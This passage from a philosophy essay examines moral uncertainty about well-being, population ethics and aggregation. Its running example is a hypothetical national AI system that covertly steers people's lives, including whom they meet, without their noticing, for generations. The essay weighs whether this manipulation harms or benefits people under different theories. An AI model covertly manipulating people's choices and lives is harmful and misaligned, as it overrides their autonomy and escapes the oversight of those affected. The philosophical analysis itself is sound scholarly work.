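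If the steering also makes Nora happier, hedonism counts in its favour and there is no longer a tie. Suppose your credence is 0.2 in hedonism and 0.8 in the list theory that puts Nora 13 units behind Lena, and that the steering adds 12 units of pleasure:

expected change = (0.2 × 12) + (0.8 × (12 − 13)) = 2.4 − 0.8 = +1.6

The steering has positive expected value even though you think it is four times as likely to leave her worse off as better off. With these credences, it breaks even at a gain of 10.4 units, compared with 13 if you were certain of the list theory.

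### No shared unit

That calculation assumes that a unit of pleasure is worth the same on both theories. You could instead assume that Lena's life as a whole is equally good on both. On hedonism, all 50 units would then have to come from her pleasure, so each unit of pleasure would count for nearly twice as much as on the list theory. The steering would break even at about 8.8 units instead of 10.4. We can't determine which assumption to make from either theory.

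Bykvist is fairly optimistic about comparing theories of well-being because they are all about what is good for a person, whereas utilitarianism and Kantian ethics use very different notions of value. He gives the example of a choice between a museum and a spa. On Mill's theory, the museum's higher pleasure is worth 10 and the spa's lower pleasure is worth 2. On a theory that considers only the quantity of pleasure, the museum is worth 4 and the spa 5. Someone who weights these values by how confident she is in each theory should go to the museum unless she is more than eight-ninths sure that only quantity matters. But this result depends on the two theories' values already sharing a scale, and the example doesn't provide a way to find one.

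MacAskill and colleagues suggest one way to find a scale. Their character Abel doesn't know whether pleasure is valuable, or accomplishment, or both, but he is sure how he would weigh them against each other if both were. They argue that it isn't irrational for him to use the same weighting when he compares the view that only pleasure matters with the view that only accomplishment does.

Someone like Abel can defend the first calculation, with its break-even point of 10.4, because pleasure is also on the objective list. Desire theories are harder to include because the intensity of a wish isn't a quantity of pleasure. A person would need a view on how to weigh one against the other if both mattered, and many people don't have one.

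For theories that can't be compared, MacAskill and colleagues propose adjusting each theory's values to have the same spread across the available options before weighing them by credence. A theory's influence then depends on your confidence in it, not on the scale it uses. However, if the only options are to steer Nora or not, the adjustment makes the difference between them equally large on every theory, so the option favored by more of your credence is always chosen. With a credence of 0.8 in the list theory, you would reject the steering whether it added 1 unit of pleasure or 12.9. The method avoids inventing an exchange rate, but it ignores the size of the benefit, which seems to matter.

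A theory that sets very high stakes causes the opposite problem. Suppose you give 1% credence to a view on which losing autonomy is as bad as losing a million units of pleasure. Your expected loss from that view alone is 10,000 units, and no realistic gain in health could outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes the general problem, in which unlikely considerations with very high stakes implausibly dominate people's decisions. Priority for autonomy is hard to believe even as a theory of well-being, and it would be strange if a small credence in it were enough to determine the decision.

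### A loss for everyone

Nora's country relies on a single AI system, and many countries could come to rely on systems like it. People who don't notice the steering have no reason to stop it, so it might continue for generations. Suppose each person loses 1 unit of well-being, or 2% of a life as good as Lena's. Across 8 billion people, the loss equals all the well-being in 160 million such lives. After fifty generations of the same size, it equals the well-being in 8 billion such lives. If each person loses 13 units, the total reaches that level within four generations.

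On this way of counting, a modest loss to each person can add up to a catastrophe. But if steering leaves each person 2 units better off overall, steering more people for longer increases the total gain. So we have to know whether the effect on one person is good or bad before we multiply it.

We also need assumptions about how to add up well-being, which go beyond any theory of what well-being is. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* says that every plausible ethical view holds that well-being matters in principle. But someone can agree with this and still deny that 8 billion small losses are as bad as 160 million large ones, since none of the 8 billion people has lost anything close to a life. This objection is weaker if each person loses 13 units, which is about a quarter of the good in her life.

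*Elements and Types of Utilitarianism* lists aggregationism, the view that we can add up the value of different people's lives, as one of four elements that all utilitarian theories share. Classical utilitarians also accept hedonism and the total view of population ethics, on which extra happy lives make the world better. They are therefore the most willing to add up small losses over billions of lives. But as hedonists, they find no loss in a steered life that is just as pleasant, so they have nothing to add up. The total loss is catastrophic only if we combine their way of adding with a different theory of well-being.

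The other main views in population ethics give different results for a long steered future. On the average view, only average well-being matters, so if everyone from now on scores 37 instead of 50, the average is at most 13 units lower, however long the steering lasts. MacAskill and colleagues explain that on a critical-level view, a new life makes the world better only if its well-being is above a certain level, and worse if it is below. If that level is 40, each new steered life counts as −3, rather than the 37 it adds on the total view, and a long steered future is worse than one with no people in it.

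Someone unsure about population ethics again has to decide how to compare the views. MacAskill and colleagues discuss Brian Hedden's example of a choice that increases the population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halves average happiness. If one unit of average well-being counts the same as one unit of total well-being, weighting each view by your credence in it favours the larger population unless you are more than 99.9999999916% sure of the average view. Hedden thinks this result is crazy, though some philosophers are inclined to accept it. Similarly, a small credence in the total view could make almost any lasting loss look catastrophic.

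Finally, on person-affecting views, bringing a new person into existence is neither good nor bad in itself. A system that decides who meets whom also affects who has children together, so after a few generations almost no one alive would have existed without the steering. The steering leaves people like Nora, who were already alive when it began, worse off than they would have been. But a woman whose parents met because the system introduced them would not otherwise have existed, so she would have had no unsteered life. Comparing her with Lena can still show that her life lacks something good, but not that the steering made her worse off.
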